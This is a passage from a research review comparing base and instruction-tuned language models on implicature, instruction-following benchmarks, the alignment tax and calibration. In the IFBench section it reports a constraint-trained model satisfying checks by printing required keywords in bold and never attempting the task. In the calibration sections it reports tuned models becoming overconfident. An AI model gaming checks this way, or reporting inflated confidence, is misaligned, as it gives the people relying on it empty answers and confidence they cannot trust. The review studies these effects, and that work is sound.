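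However, the study didn't test T5, the base model behind both T0 and Flan-T5, so it cannot show how tuning affected their scores. The two groups also differ in more than how their developers wrote the instructions. The models tuned by example were mostly larger and newer, and some may also have had reinforcement learning. Ruis and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot be certain of the cause. They base their explanation on ten models from two companies that all did well, and tuning on varied instructions was the most obvious thing these models shared.

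A direct test would tune one base model twice on the same tasks and the same amount of text, once with shared instructions and once with individual ones. The closest existing test is OpenAI's comparison of GPT-3 tuned on contractors' examples with GPT-3 tuned on FLAN or T0. The model tuned on more varied requests also did better there, but the comparison measured preference, not implied meaning. In *Understand the Implication* (2025), models trained on written-out reasoning recovered implicatures 11.12% better than models trained only on the correct labels. The form of tuning data can therefore matter, but these models were trained on implicatures themselves, so it is unclear how much a general mix of instructions would help.

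### Newer base models

Ruis and colleagues extended a straight line through two model sizes to estimate that a base model like GPT-3 would need 642 billion parameters to match people. Later base models improved while staying far smaller than that. Yu, Zeng and colleagues repeated the zero-shot test on some of them in *The Pragmatic Mind of Machines* (2025). OLMo-2 with 7 billion parameters scored 71.7%, higher than GPT-3 had scored with five examples. The 32-billion-parameter version scored 75.5%, higher than every zero-shot result in the original study except GPT-4's. Even Qwen3-0.6B, with less than a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters, scored 63.8%.

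Yu and colleagues credit the improvement to larger and better sets of pretraining text. Assistant-style text in mid-training could also have contributed. They did not report the tuned versions' scores on this test, so it is unclear how much tuning still adds. The base models of 2022 scored close to random under zero-shot prompts, but Yu and colleagues' results show that this is no longer true of base models in general.

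For matched comparisons, Yu and colleagues built a different test, AltPrag. Each item gives a question and two replies that mean roughly the same thing but have different effects. For example, a man asked whether he is going to the gym might admit that he has been slacking and needs to catch up, or he might ask whether he ever does anything else on a Friday. The model has to explain the intention behind one reply and why a speaker might prefer it to the other. The 1,300 items came from 650 pairs of replies, each presented in both orders. All the models received the same prompt, which other researchers had designed to make base models respond like assistants.

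GPT-4.1 judged the explanations. Base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters averaged about 6 out of 10, and models trained with both SFT and DPO generally scored 8 or more. In five of the six families, SFT models won between 61% and 74% of direct comparisons with their base models. In the sixth, OLMo-2 32B, the base model won 56.7% of the comparisons. The DPO versions won at least 80% of their comparisons with the base models in every family.

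These gains are large, but the task also tests writing, because models have to explain an intention. A base model might understand the reply and still lose because its explanation was loose or drifted off topic. The judge's reference explanations came from GPT-4o, itself a tuned model, though people had checked them for accuracy. Yu and colleagues compared the judge with two trained annotators on 50 pairs for each comparison and found moderate to substantial agreement. This makes a badly mistaken judge less likely, but a well-organised explanation can sway people too. The result for OLMo-2 32B may reflect the same problem in reverse. SFT is unlikely to have removed the model's understanding of conversation, but it could have taught the model to give shorter or plainer explanations. The Allen Institute for AI tuned all the models with several stages, so other methods might produce a different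 pattern.

Newer tests of implied meaning tend to provide little evidence about the effect of tuning, because they concentrate on models that people use. *PILAPS* (2026), for example, covers English and Mandarin Chinese with two-option questions like those of Ruis and colleagues, but all eight of its models are instruction-tuned. These tests do show that tuned models still perform worse than people. In *DRInQ* (2026), models remained below the human average under every prompt tried. In *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models* (2026), people scored 78% on naturally occurring implicatures and the best model, Llama 3.3 70B, scored 60%. On constructed examples, people scored 91% and GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 81%.

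The same paper describes a control that would be useful in comparisons of base and tuned models. The researchers removed the speaker's words and asked only about the implied belief. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B still got every item right in one category, the inference from "some" to "not all", so they could evidently produce the usual answer without the conversation. Ruis and colleagues had run a partial check of this kind, giving GPT-4 and a version of GPT-3.5 the questions without the replies. With no examples in the prompt, the models scored 49% and 54%, about chance, so the questions alone do not reveal the answers in their test.

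Tuned models can also need the right prompt to show their full ability. The philosopher Paul Grice explained implicature by listeners' assumption that speakers are trying to be relevant, truthful and suitably informative. *Pragmatic Theories Enhance Understanding of Implied Meanings in LLMs* (2025) found that adding a statement of his theory to the prompt raised accuracy by 3 to nearly 10 points, with the smallest gain for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the largest for Microsoft's Phi-4. Phi-4's gain is about as large as the gap between Cohere's base and tuned models with five examples.

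### Instructions that a program can check

Following an explicit instruction is a different skill from understanding an implied meaning, and it is easier to score. IFEval, which Google researchers introduced in 2023, adds constraints to ordinary requests, such as a minimum number of words or a required keyword, and checks each one with a short program. The test has 541 prompts containing 834 constraints. Prompt-level accuracy is the share of prompts for which the response meets every constraint, while instruction-level accuracy is the share of all constraints met. *On the Information Loss of Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) reports that a further-trained version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct met 77.6% of the constraints but fully satisfied only 70.2% of the prompts. Strict scoring checks the response as written, while loose scoring first removes things like an introductory line or bold type.

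Some responses satisfy IFEval's constraints by accident. *DIAL* (2026) reports that models passed about 10% of IFEval when the prompt left the constraints out, so a model that scores 10% might not be following them at all.

Direct comparisons of base and tuned models on IFEval are hard to find. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, tested several matched pairs but gave no scores for the base models, because these have no chat template. A tester could work around this by putting the request in plain text with a few worked examples. A base model would probably still do badly on some constraints, such as length limits, which are hard to meet for a model that doesn't reliably stop.

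Tülu 3, an 8-billion-parameter model built on Llama 3.1, scored 72.8% on IFEval after SFT, 81.1% after DPO and 82.4% at the end of its training. These scores may overstate how well it follows instructions in general, because IFEval uses only 25 kinds of constraint and many developers train on the same kinds. Pyatkin and colleagues therefore wrote IFBench, which has 300 prompts and 58 new kinds of constraint, such as writing two statements for every question. Tülu 3 scored 20.7%, 25.5% and 28.9% on it after the same three stages.

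The researchers interpret the low IFBench scores as evidence that models have overfitted to IFEval. This is probably part of the explanation, but they also chose difficult constraints for IFBench, so a model trained on neither set might score lower on IFBench too. Between SFT and the end of training, Tülu 3 gained 9.6 points on IFEval and 8.2 on IFBench. We would expect a smaller gain on IFBench if it had learned only IFEval's 25 constraints.

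Pyatkin and colleagues then trained base and tuned models with RLVR, rewarding them whenever their output passed the checking program for a constraint. The training used IFEval's constraints and 29 others, none of which appear in IFBench.

| Starting model | IFEval before (%) | IFEval after (%) | IFBench before (%) | IFBench after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B base | not tested | 88.2 | not tested | 54.1 |
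| Tülu 3 8B after DPO | 81.1 | 92.2 | 25.5 | 44.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B base | not tested | 87.8 | not tested | 53.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 74.7 | 89.1 | 31.3 | 45.9 |
| OLMo 2 base | not tested | 70.4 | not tested | 46.6 |
| OLMo 2 Instruct | 61.7 | 74.5 | 16.7 | 44.6 |

The models that started from a base version finished within about 4 points of those that started from a tuned version on IFEval, and ahead of them on IFBench. So models can learn to satisfy constraints, even new ones, without ordinary instruction tuning if a program can supply the reward. The base models' lead on IFBench may be due more to reasoning than to their starting point. Pyatkin and colleagues gave them a template that encouraged them to reason before answering, but describe the tuned models as keeping their own templates. Without scores from before training, we also can't tell how much the base models learned and how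 much they could already have done with a good prompt.

A model can also satisfy a prompt's constraints without being helpful. One prompt asked how far a flower shop should cut its prices to earn the most profit, and required certain keywords, a minimum length and highlighted sections. A model trained to satisfy such constraints printed the keywords in bold over and over and never attempted the problem. The model trained from Qwen2.5 base scored 87.8% on IFEval but only 1.1 on AlpacaEval 2, in which a language model judges the quality of whole answers. Tülu 3 fell from 33.5 to 21.3 on the same test after the constraint training. When GPT-4.1 was asked to ignore the constraints and judge only how well responses answered the request, it rated those from before the training higher. Adding a reward for general quality raised Tülu 3's AlpacaEval score to 31.6, but the model lost several points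 on IFEval and most of its gain on IFBench.

### Where the gains run out

Other results suggest that the gains depend heavily on what the tuning covers. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) compares the same model after SFT and after reinforcement learning. Its strict prompt-level score rose from 66.4% to 82.8% on IFEval and from 21.7% to 44.3% on IFBench. On a Hindi version of IFEval, it fell from 52.7% to 50.6%, a change that could be chance but is clearly not a gain like the English one. Coverage may matter within a language too. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) found that tuning on small, carefully selected datasets improved results on tests of knowledge and answer quality, but tuning on the full dataset was consistently better for IFEval.

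Scores also depend on which instructions a test includes. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) reports that even a capable model could not solve several of IFEval's test cases from the prompt alone, so failures on those cases are not evidence about tuning. *Inverse IFEval* (2025) uses instructions that go against habits models tend to acquire in training, such as a request for code without comments. Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct scored 40.3% and 43.3% on the test's two language versions. Those habits may come from instruction tuning, so a base model with a good few-shot prompt could conceivably do better on some items. Testing the Qwen3 base models would be a simple way to check this.

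In at least one matched pair, instruction tuning brought no gain. *How2Everything* (2026) tests whether models can write step-by-step instructions for practical tasks, and it includes scores for OLMo-2 1B throughout its training. The base model scored 1.59 at the end of ordinary pretraining and 6.39 after mid-training, then 5.96 after instruction tuning. These scores are low, however, so the model may have had too little knowledge of the tasks for instruction tuning to help.

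## Standard tasks before and after tuning: the alignment tax

Instruction tuning can make a model a better assistant but worse at tasks that its base model handled well. Researchers call this loss an alignment tax. Ouyang and colleagues found that contractors preferred InstructGPT's outputs, but its scores fell on public tests of reading comprehension and translation. The researchers worried because such losses give developers a reason to avoid the training method. Later comparisons have mostly found smaller losses or none, and some of the original loss probably came from how the tests were scored. Tuning can also harm calibration and reduce the variety of a model's answers, which accuracy scores don't measure.

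### InstructGPT's scores on public tests

SQuADv2 and DROP both give the model a passage and a question about it. Some SQuADv2 passages don't contain the answer, and the model should then reply "Not in background". DROP questions often need a comparison or some arithmetic, such as finding the second largest of five age groups from their shares of a city's population. A program scores both tests by F1, which measures how closely the words of an answer match those of a reference answer. The translation test uses BLEU, a similar score based on short runs of words shared with a human translation. In RTE, the model judges whether a statement reasonably follows from a passage.

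The table gives scores for the 175-billion-parameter models. "RLHF alone" means reinforcement learning without the pretraining text that the researchers mixed in when training the final InstructGPT.

| Test | GPT-3 | SFT | RLHF alone | RLHF with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2, few-shot (F1) | 69.75 | 65.90 | 51.95 | 69.93 |
| DROP, few-shot (F1) | 35.27 | 35.85 | 27.78 | 33.34 |
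| DROP, zero-shot (F1) | 27.53 | 15.79 | 13.08 | 15.23 |
| French to English, few-shot (BLEU) | 39.93 | 35.07 | 26.58 | 36.76 |
| HellaSwag, few-shot (% correct) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| RTE, few-shot (% correct) | 61.4 | 70.0 | 71.1 | 76.5 |

RLHF alone lowered the model's few-shot score by about a quarter on SQuADv2, a fifth on DROP and a third on translation. Mixing in pretraining text brought the SQuADv2 score back to GPT-3's level and recovered about three quarters of the few-shot losses on DROP and translation, but the zero-shot DROP score barely recovered.

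The model in the SFT column went through the contractors' examples 16 times, but reinforcement learning started from a separate model that went through them twice, with 10% pretraining text mixed in. The column is therefore not quite an intermediate stage, but it still shows that training on examples lowered some scores and raised others. On QuAC, a test with a series of questions about one passage, the SFT model scored 48.77 with few-shot prompts, compared with 45.38 for GPT-3 and 36.00 for RLHF alone.

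Accuracy on RTE rose from 61.4% for GPT-3 to 76.5% for InstructGPT. On a test of 277 questions, that is about 42 more correct answers, which is too many to attribute to chance. However, the largest GPT-3 did worse on RTE than the 6-billion-parameter version, which scored 68.2%. A much larger model is unlikely to be worse at judging what follows from a passage, so it may have favored "yes" or "no" regardless of the question, as Cohere's Command seems to have done on implicatures when given no examples. InstructGPT's gain could come partly from removing this bias. Among the 6-billion-parameter models, the gain was only 1.5 points.

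### Worse answers or longer ones

F1 penalises extra words even when the answer is right. It combines precision $P$, the share of the answer's words that appear in the reference, with recall $R$, the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer:

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The reference answer to the question about age groups is "25 to 44". Suppose a model replies "People aged 25 to 44 came second". The reply contains all three reference words, so recall is 1, but precision is 3/7, which makes F1 0.6 even though the answer is correct. Tuning that teaches a model to reply in sentences could therefore lower its F1 without making it any worse at reading.

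Ouyang and colleagues did not test whether longer answers explain the losses, but their DROP scores offer some evidence that they do. After SFT, the zero-shot score fell by nearly 12 points, while the few-shot score rose slightly. The few-shot prompt adds four passages with solved questions, which show the model how short an answer should be. Four passages are unlikely to restore a lost ability to read and calculate, so most of the zero-shot drop probably came from how the model answered. The same explanation fits InstructGPT, which did nearly as well as GPT-3 on DROP with examples and much worse without them.

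Longer answers probably don't account for all of the damage from RLHF alone. The model trained that way scored 7.5 points below GPT-3 on DROP even with the solved passages, although it may have ignored the short answers in them. HellaSwag is better evidence because it is scored by likelihood, without a written answer. RLHF alone lowered accuracy there by about 3 points with few-shot prompts and 4 with zero-shot prompts. Wordiness cannot explain this loss, though the loss is much smaller than the one on SQuADv2. Translation results are harder to interpret, because a translated sentence leaves little room for padding, but BLEU also penalizes good translations worded differently from the reference.

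The set-up also helped GPT-3, because the testers cut off every written answer at the first line break, which removed any further questions a base model might invent. This is reasonable for a reading test, but it means the scores don't reflect the behaviour that contractors disliked most when they compared whole outputs. A model could therefore lose points on SQuADv2 while becoming much more useful to OpenAI's customers.

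### How pretraining text reduced the tax

The final InstructGPT models learned to maximise an objective with three parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\left[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi^{\mathrm{RL}}(y\mid x)}{\pi^{\mathrm{SFT}}(y\mid x)}\right]+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\log\pi^{\mathrm{RL}}(z)\big]$$

Here $x$ is a customer's prompt, $y$ is the model's reply and $z$ is a piece of pretraining text. $\pi^{\mathrm{RL}}$ is the model in training, and $\pi^{\mathrm{SFT}}$ is the fine-tuned model it started from.

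The reward $r(x,y)$ pushes the model towards replies that the reward model scores highly.

The $\beta$ term is the KL penalty, which lowers the reward when the model makes its replies much likelier than the SFT model would. It is meant to stop the model from drifting into odd text that the reward model overrates. As a hypothetical example, suppose a reply has 100 tokens and the model gives each one 1.2 times the probability that the SFT model does. With the researchers' setting of $\beta=0.02$, the penalty is $0.02\times100\times\ln 1.2$, or about 0.36 points of reward.

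The last part is the ordinary pretraining objective, which rewards the model for predicting text from GPT-3's training data. The researchers set its weight $\gamma$ to 27.8 and used eight pieces of pretraining text for every reply in reinforcement learning. This roughly doubled the training time. For the models trained by RLHF alone, $\gamma$ was 0.

Ouyang and colleagues tested whether a stronger KL penalty, which also keeps the model close to an earlier version, could replace the pretraining term in the 1.3-billion-parameter model. They removed that term, measured drift from the original GPT-3 instead of the SFT model, and raised $\beta$ as far as 2.0, 100 times the usual value. Scores on SQuADv2 and DROP still did not fully recover, and the reward fell considerably. A pretraining weight of 20 or more was enough to recover the losses on both tests at this size.

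This is probably because the two terms apply to different text. The KL penalty compares models only on replies to customers' prompts, which were mostly requests for writing, brainstorming and the like, so it has little direct influence on how the model handles a French sentence or a passage about census figures. Pretraining text covers a far wider range, so it gives the model continued practice at skills that customers' prompts seldom require. The researchers similarly concluded that the pretraining data itself is critical for keeping the base model's abilities.

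The remedy's effectiveness also depends on when training stops. In another test on the small model, the researchers kept the pretraining term but ran reinforcement learning for twice as long. The model's scores on DROP and SQuADv2 began above GPT-3's and ended slightly below. A tax measured at one checkpoint therefore reflects training length as well as method. Another possible remedy is to average the weights of models from before and after tuning, which researchers have studied partly for its effect on calibration.

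### Whether larger models lose less

Ouyang and colleagues' scores for three model sizes show no steady trend. The table gives the change in score from the GPT-3 model of the same size, with few-shot prompts.

| Change from GPT-3 | 1.3 billion | 6 billion | 175 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2, RLHF alone | −10.75 | −9.99 | −17.80 |
| SQuADv2, with pretraining text | −0.53 | +1.45 | +0.18 |
| DROP, RLHF alone | −3.82 | −2.97 | −7.49 |
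| DROP, with pretraining text | −1.54 | −0.69 | −1.93 |
| Translation, RLHF alone | −9.72 | −5.53 | −13.35 |
| Translation, with pretraining text | −3.70 | −1.93 | −3.17 |

The 6-billion-parameter model did best in every row, and the largest model lost the most under RLHF alone. Part of that could be due to the training settings, because the researchers scanned a range of learning rates for the two smaller models but could try only two for the largest.

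Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic reported a clearer pattern the same year in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). Their small models did worse on standard tests after RLHF, while their 13- and 52-billion-parameter models improved with zero-shot prompts and stayed about level with few-shot ones. The two teams used different models, training data and tests, so their results don't establish how size affects the tax in general. Together, they do show that a large model can avoid the tax, but that size alone doesn't ensure it will.

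### GPT-4's exams

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares the base and tuned versions of a much stronger model on the multiple-choice parts of exams written for people. The base model averaged 73.7% and the tuned model 74.0%. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4's ability on exams came mainly from pretraining and that RLHF did not significantly affect it.

After tuning, GPT-4's scores rose on some exams and fell on others. SAT Math fell from 91.4% to 86.2%, while GRE Quantitative rose from 57.5% to 67.5%. Both exams test school mathematics, so tuning is unlikely to have made GPT-4 generally better or worse at the subject. Single exams are also short, and on one with 40 questions, a change of ten points is only four answers. The average is therefore more reliable than any one exam, although it could still hide real gains and losses that cancel out.

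OpenAI left free-response questions out of the comparison because its method of sampling written answers probably favours a model that can follow instructions. This was a sensible way to compare what the two versions knew, but it removed the questions on which tuning was most likely to help. The near-tie therefore applies only to multiple-choice questions, and the base model could still have been much less useful than the tuned one for drafting an essay.

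GPT-4's result may look so different from the losses under RLHF alone because the model is more capable, because multiple-choice marking does not penalise longer answers, or because OpenAI used pretraining text or some other remedy during tuning. OpenAI did not disclose its training method, so outsiders cannot tell which of these reasons apply.

Readers also need to check which version of GPT-4 produced a given score. The scores in the exam table, including the bar exam, come from the tuned model. The scores on standard research benchmarks, such as 86.4% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, come from the base model with few-shot prompts. The base model also scored 92.0% on GSM8K, but OpenAI had included part of the GSM8K training set in the pretraining data, so a comparison on that benchmark would start from a base model already trained on examples of the task.

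### Population statistics and small points of grammar

More recent comparisons on open models also find little sign of a general tax. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* tests whether models know how common things are in different parts of the US population. For example, a task might ask how the rate of diabetes varies with age and income. The comparison of base and tuned models used 94 tasks, each with a yes-or-no outcome and between two and five characteristics of a person. The scores follow

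$$S=100\times\max\left(1-\frac{D_{\text{model}}}{D_{\text{baseline}}},\,0\right)$$

where $D$ is the average distance from the true rates. The baseline is the better of two uninformed strategies, which are to answer 50% for everyone or to treat the commoner outcome as certain. If the baseline were off by 0.30 and the model by 0.24, the model would score 20.

The tuned versions of all five models tested (Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B and 70B, Gemma 3 27B and DeepSeek 7B) scored the same as or better than their base models on most tasks. On a number of tasks, tuning raised the score from zero. Scores fell on a few tasks, mainly in the DeepSeek and Gemma families. The researchers conclude that tuning does not substantially change performance.

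These results are weak evidence that tuning does not harm this sort of knowledge, because the models had little performance to lose. Scores cannot go below zero, so a model that started at zero could only stay level or improve. The best open models averaged 33 out of 100 on the 94 tasks. On 63 of those tasks, giving the national average for everyone would have earned 46. Tuning may also have helped models use the lettered answers without teaching them anything about the population.

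A tuned model can also do slightly worse than its base model on one task and clearly better on another. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, the tuned Qwen3 models were slightly worse than the base models at choosing between "a" and "an" but better at choosing between "is" and "are". For example, "Someone who handles financial records is" should continue with "an" because the next word is "accountant", and "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there" should continue with "is" because the next number is 1.

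The base models could do the subtraction, since they still gave the right number when the researchers supplied the wrong verb. They had trouble working out the number early enough to choose a verb that agreed with it. So even a clear gain on a task that involves arithmetic need not mean that tuning taught arithmetic.

### Recalling facts

Factual recall might show a tax, since training on conversations and reasoning might displace facts learned in pretraining. In *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs*, Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues (2025) tested recall in several kinds of tuned model, and their results for Qwen2.5-32B include the base version. In the test, MedConceptsQA, the model must choose the description that belongs to a medical code, such as 57.95, which in one coding system means replacement of a urinary catheter.

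The researchers asked for the answer alone in one prompt and for an explanation too in another. In a third, "structured" prompt, they told the model to work through the coding system from broad categories to the specific code. Each model answered every question three times, and the researchers scored its most frequent answer.

| Qwen2.5-32B version | Answer only (%) | With explanation (%) | Structured (%) |
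|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 22.1 | 33.2 | 40.4 |
| Distilled | 37.5 | 38.0 | 44.7 |
| Instruct | 37.9 | 47.5 | 46.9 |
| Reasoning | 48.2 | 51.3 | 50.5 |

The instruct version is the ordinary assistant. The reasoning version writes out a long chain of thought before answering, and the distilled version learned by imitating chains that another model, DeepSeek-R1, wrote.

When prompted for only the answer, the base model did about as well as guessing among four options. A structured prompt raised its score to 40.4%, slightly above the instruct model's score without that prompt. With the structured prompt, the gap between base and instruct shrank from 15.8 points to 6.5. At least part of the apparent gain in knowledge was therefore an improvement in retrieving or reporting knowledge the base model already had. The remaining gap is harder to interpret because a base model may not follow a structured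 prompt as well as a tuned one does.

Zhang and colleagues also compared the models' internal activations on 100 medical codes. The base and instruct models had very similar activations for statements of the facts, with an average cosine similarity of 0.976, where 1 means that two patterns point in the same direction. For questions about the same facts, the average was 0.966. The researchers take this as a sign that tuning mainly changes how a model processes questions. But the difference is small, and similar activations don't prove that two models can recall the same facts. The distilled model was less similar to the base model, averaging 0.892 for statements and 0.808 for questions.

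Across eight pairs of instruct and reasoning models, the reasoning model usually recalled more when the prompt asked only for an answer. On MedConceptsQA, DeepSeek-R1 scored 77.8% and its instruct counterpart, DeepSeek-V3, scored 54.1%. A structured prompt narrowed this 23.7-point gap to 7.5 points. The same prompt reversed the order for Qwen3-235B, where the instruct model scored 63.1% and the reasoning model scored 58.0%. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that these comparisons cannot isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because each released model may have gone through several kinds of training.

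When developers release checkpoints from every training stage, researchers can narrow down where a change occurs. In Tülu 3, for example, most of the improvement on IFEval after SFT came with DPO, before any RLVR. Olmo 3's checkpoints allow the same comparison and also cover mid-training. However, each stage introduces both new data and a new method, so a change in score alone does not show which was responsible.

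Zhang and colleagues therefore ran a controlled experiment on two Qwen3 instruct models. They used reinforcement learning to train the models on questions they had previously got wrong, about obscure facts that probably never appeared in the pretraining text. They then tested the models on facts that were common in the pretraining text but that the models had also failed to recall. The test questions involved different kinds of relation from the training questions, so the models could not reuse what they had practised.

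By design, both models started at 0% on the test. Reinforcement learning raised the 8-billion-parameter model to 10.1% and the 30-billion-parameter model to 7.05%, while SFT on the same questions raised them to only 0.96% and 0.64%. Since the models had never trained on the test facts, the improvement must have come largely from better access to what they already stored. They still missed about nine in ten of the facts. Because the experiment began with tuned models, it doesn't measure how much the first round of instruction tuning had helped or hurt.

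How the models practised seems to have mattered more than the algorithm. The 8-billion-parameter model reached 2.40% after training on a fixed set of its own correct answers, and 9.62% when the researchers kept replacing that set with new answers from the latest version of the model. The higher score was close to the result of full reinforcement learning. The usual form of SFT uses answers written in advance by someone else, so the model gets no such practice at searching its own memory.

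Reasoning models can also do worse on easy questions. In another test, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 had to trace two patent codes back to the nearest category that contained both. On the shortest paths, V3 scored 0.865 out of 1 for path accuracy and R1 scored 0.725. R1 did better than V3 on longer paths and led by 0.107 on those with six steps. Each path length had only 20 questions, so the exact length at which R1 overtakes V3 is uncertain.

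## Calibration: whether confidence still matches accuracy

Most tests for an alignment tax ignore how confident the model was in each answer, which matters to anyone deciding whether to rely on the answer. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. Base models are usually close to calibrated on questions with short answers. Tuned models are mostly less calibrated, often by a wide margin, even when they answer just as many questions correctly. Several methods restore much of the lost calibration, some without reducing accuracy.

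### How to measure it

The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort a model's answers into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

Here $N$ is the number of answers, $|B_m|$ is the number in bin $m$, and $M$ is the number of bins, often 10.

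Suppose model A answers 100 questions. It gives 50 answers with confidence 0.95, and 40 of them are right, an accuracy of 0.80. It gives the other 50 with confidence 0.60, and 30 of them are right, so accuracy equals confidence. Its expected calibration error (ECE) is $0.5\times0.15+0.5\times0=0.075$. Model B gets the same 70 answers right but gives the first 50 with confidence 0.80, so its ECE is 0. Someone who trusted model A's 95% confidence would expect two or three errors in those 50 answers and find ten.

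A low ECE doesn't guarantee that the confidence is useful. Model C, which gives all 100 answers a confidence of 0.70, also has an ECE of 0 if 70 are right, but its confidence doesn't help identify the wrong ones. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) describes this weakness and compares ECE with the Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). Lower scores are better, and a model gets the lowest expected score only by reporting the true probabilities. Models A, B and C score 0.211, 0.200 and 0.210, so by this measure model C is hardly better than model A.

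Expected calibration error (ECE) values from different papers are often not comparable. Some researchers count only the model's confidence in its chosen answer, while others count its confidence in every option, including many with probabilities near zero. Researchers can also measure confidence by the probability of an answer's tokens, by agreement among repeated samples, or by a percentage the model writes when asked. A model can be well calibrated on one of these measures and poorly calibrated on another.

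### GPT-4 and later models

The best-known evidence that tuning harms calibration is a pair of plots in GPT-4's technical report. OpenAI took a subset of MMLU and recorded the probability that the model gave to each of the options A, B, C and D. It sorted these probabilities into bins and plotted how often the options in each bin were correct. The base model's points lay close to the diagonal that represents perfect calibration. Tuning increased the average gap between confidence and accuracy on the same questions from 0.7 to 7.4 percentage points (an ECE of 0.007 versus 0.074), although it hardly changed GPT-4's average score on multiple-choice exams.

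Developers have published few such results since. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the reports for nine more recent models or model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, though they describe this as an illustration, not a complete survey. Outsiders can't produce the missing results for closed models.

Open models show the same pattern, often more strongly. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, tested seven pairs from the Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5 families on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question. ECE was between 0.02 and 0.07 for the base models and between 0.33 and 0.66 for the tuned models. No pair's accuracy changed by more than 3 points. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, average confidence in the Gemma family rose from around 40%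 to over 90% after tuning. Gemma 3 12B answered about 34% of those questions correctly both before and after tuning.

### Why predicting text should produce calibration

Calibration is easier to explain on multiple-choice questions, where the answer can be a single token, because pretraining directly penalises inaccurate token probabilities. On open questions, the same answer can be worded in many ways. Asked for the capital of France, a model might write "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris", so no single token's probability gives its confidence that the answer is Paris. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) offers a theory of why base models should also have semantic calibration, which is calibration over the meanings of their answers.

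They start with a function $B$ that assigns each written answer $z$ to a question $x$ to a meaning. The model's probability for meaning $k$ is the total probability of all the ways of writing it:

$$\pi_x(k)=\sum_{z:\,B(x,z)=k}p(z\mid x)$$

The meaning with the highest total probability counts as the model's answer, and that probability is its confidence. The researchers estimate this probability by sampling. If 35 of 50 sampled answers mean Paris, the model's confidence is 0.70.

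Now suppose that a base model is 70% confident on some group of questions but right on only 60% of them. Its training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct text. The part of that loss that depends on its confidence in the top meaning averages

$$-0.6\ln 0.7-0.4\ln 0.3\approx 0.696$$

If the model lowered its confidence to 0.6 on these questions, its loss would fall to about 0.673. The model could therefore reduce its loss without learning any new facts, by making every wording of its most probable answer slightly less likely. Nakkiran and colleagues prove more generally that a model is perfectly calibrated over meanings exactly when no such adjustment, based only on its current confidence, would reduce its loss.

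Nakkiran and colleagues then assume that pretraining finds any improvement that is easy for the model to learn. This is plausible because it doesn't require the model to be the best possible predictor of text, but they have proved only weaker, related claims. They also point out that developers watch the loss on held-out text and stop training before it rises.

How easy the adjustment is to learn depends on the question. To make answers that mean Paris less likely, a model may have to change the probability of an opening word such as "The". It therefore has to estimate, before writing anything, how likely its own answer is to mean Paris, though it doesn't need to know the correct answer. This is probably easy for a trivia question, but for a long calculation the model usually can't predict what answer it will reach.

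Nakkiran and colleagues tested this part of the theory directly. They added a small set of trainable weights to Qwen2.5 base models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters and trained them to predict, from the question alone, the range of answers that the original model would give. On GSM8K, the models and answer styles for which this worked well were also better calibrated. The training did not use the correct answers, so the link is unlikely to be a by-product of accuracy. But the evidence comes from only one model family and one set of questions.

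### Where calibration breaks

The theory applies to models trained to predict text, whether through pretraining or SFT. It gives no reason to expect calibration after RLHF, DPO or RLVR, because these methods don't minimise the same loss.

Rewarding correct answers could cause overconfidence. Suppose a model has two candidate answers, one with a 60% chance of being right and the other with a 40% chance. If it samples them in those proportions, it will be right $0.6^2+0.4^2=52\%$ of the time, compared with 60% if it always gives the likelier answer. Training that rewards only correct answers therefore pushes the model towards full confidence in the likelier one. A KL penalty limits this push but doesn't remove it.

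Training on human preferences can also damage calibration. Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, attribute this to "preference collapse". If 70% of people prefer one reply to another, a model that matched their preferences would split its probability between the two replies 70/30. RLHF and DPO often push the preferred reply's share much higher. Xiao and colleagues argue that this tendency carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts nearly all its probability on one letter whether or not it is correct.

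Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 experiments on base and tuned models from four families, with sizes from 0.5 to about 70 billion parameters. The questions came from two mathematics datasets and two factual ones, and every prompt included five solved examples. When the models answered in a word, a phrase or a sentence, nearly all the base models were well calibrated, including those with a billion parameters or fewer. Many of the tuned models were not, and most of those were overconfident.

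These results fit the theory, but the tuned models are a weak test of it because the theory would also have allowed them to be calibrated. A closer comparison used the base Mistral 7B model, a version after SFT, and a version after both SFT and DPO. The DPO version was much worse calibrated than the other two. This suggests that preference training, rather than instruction tuning in general, worsened calibration, although the DPO stage also introduced new data.

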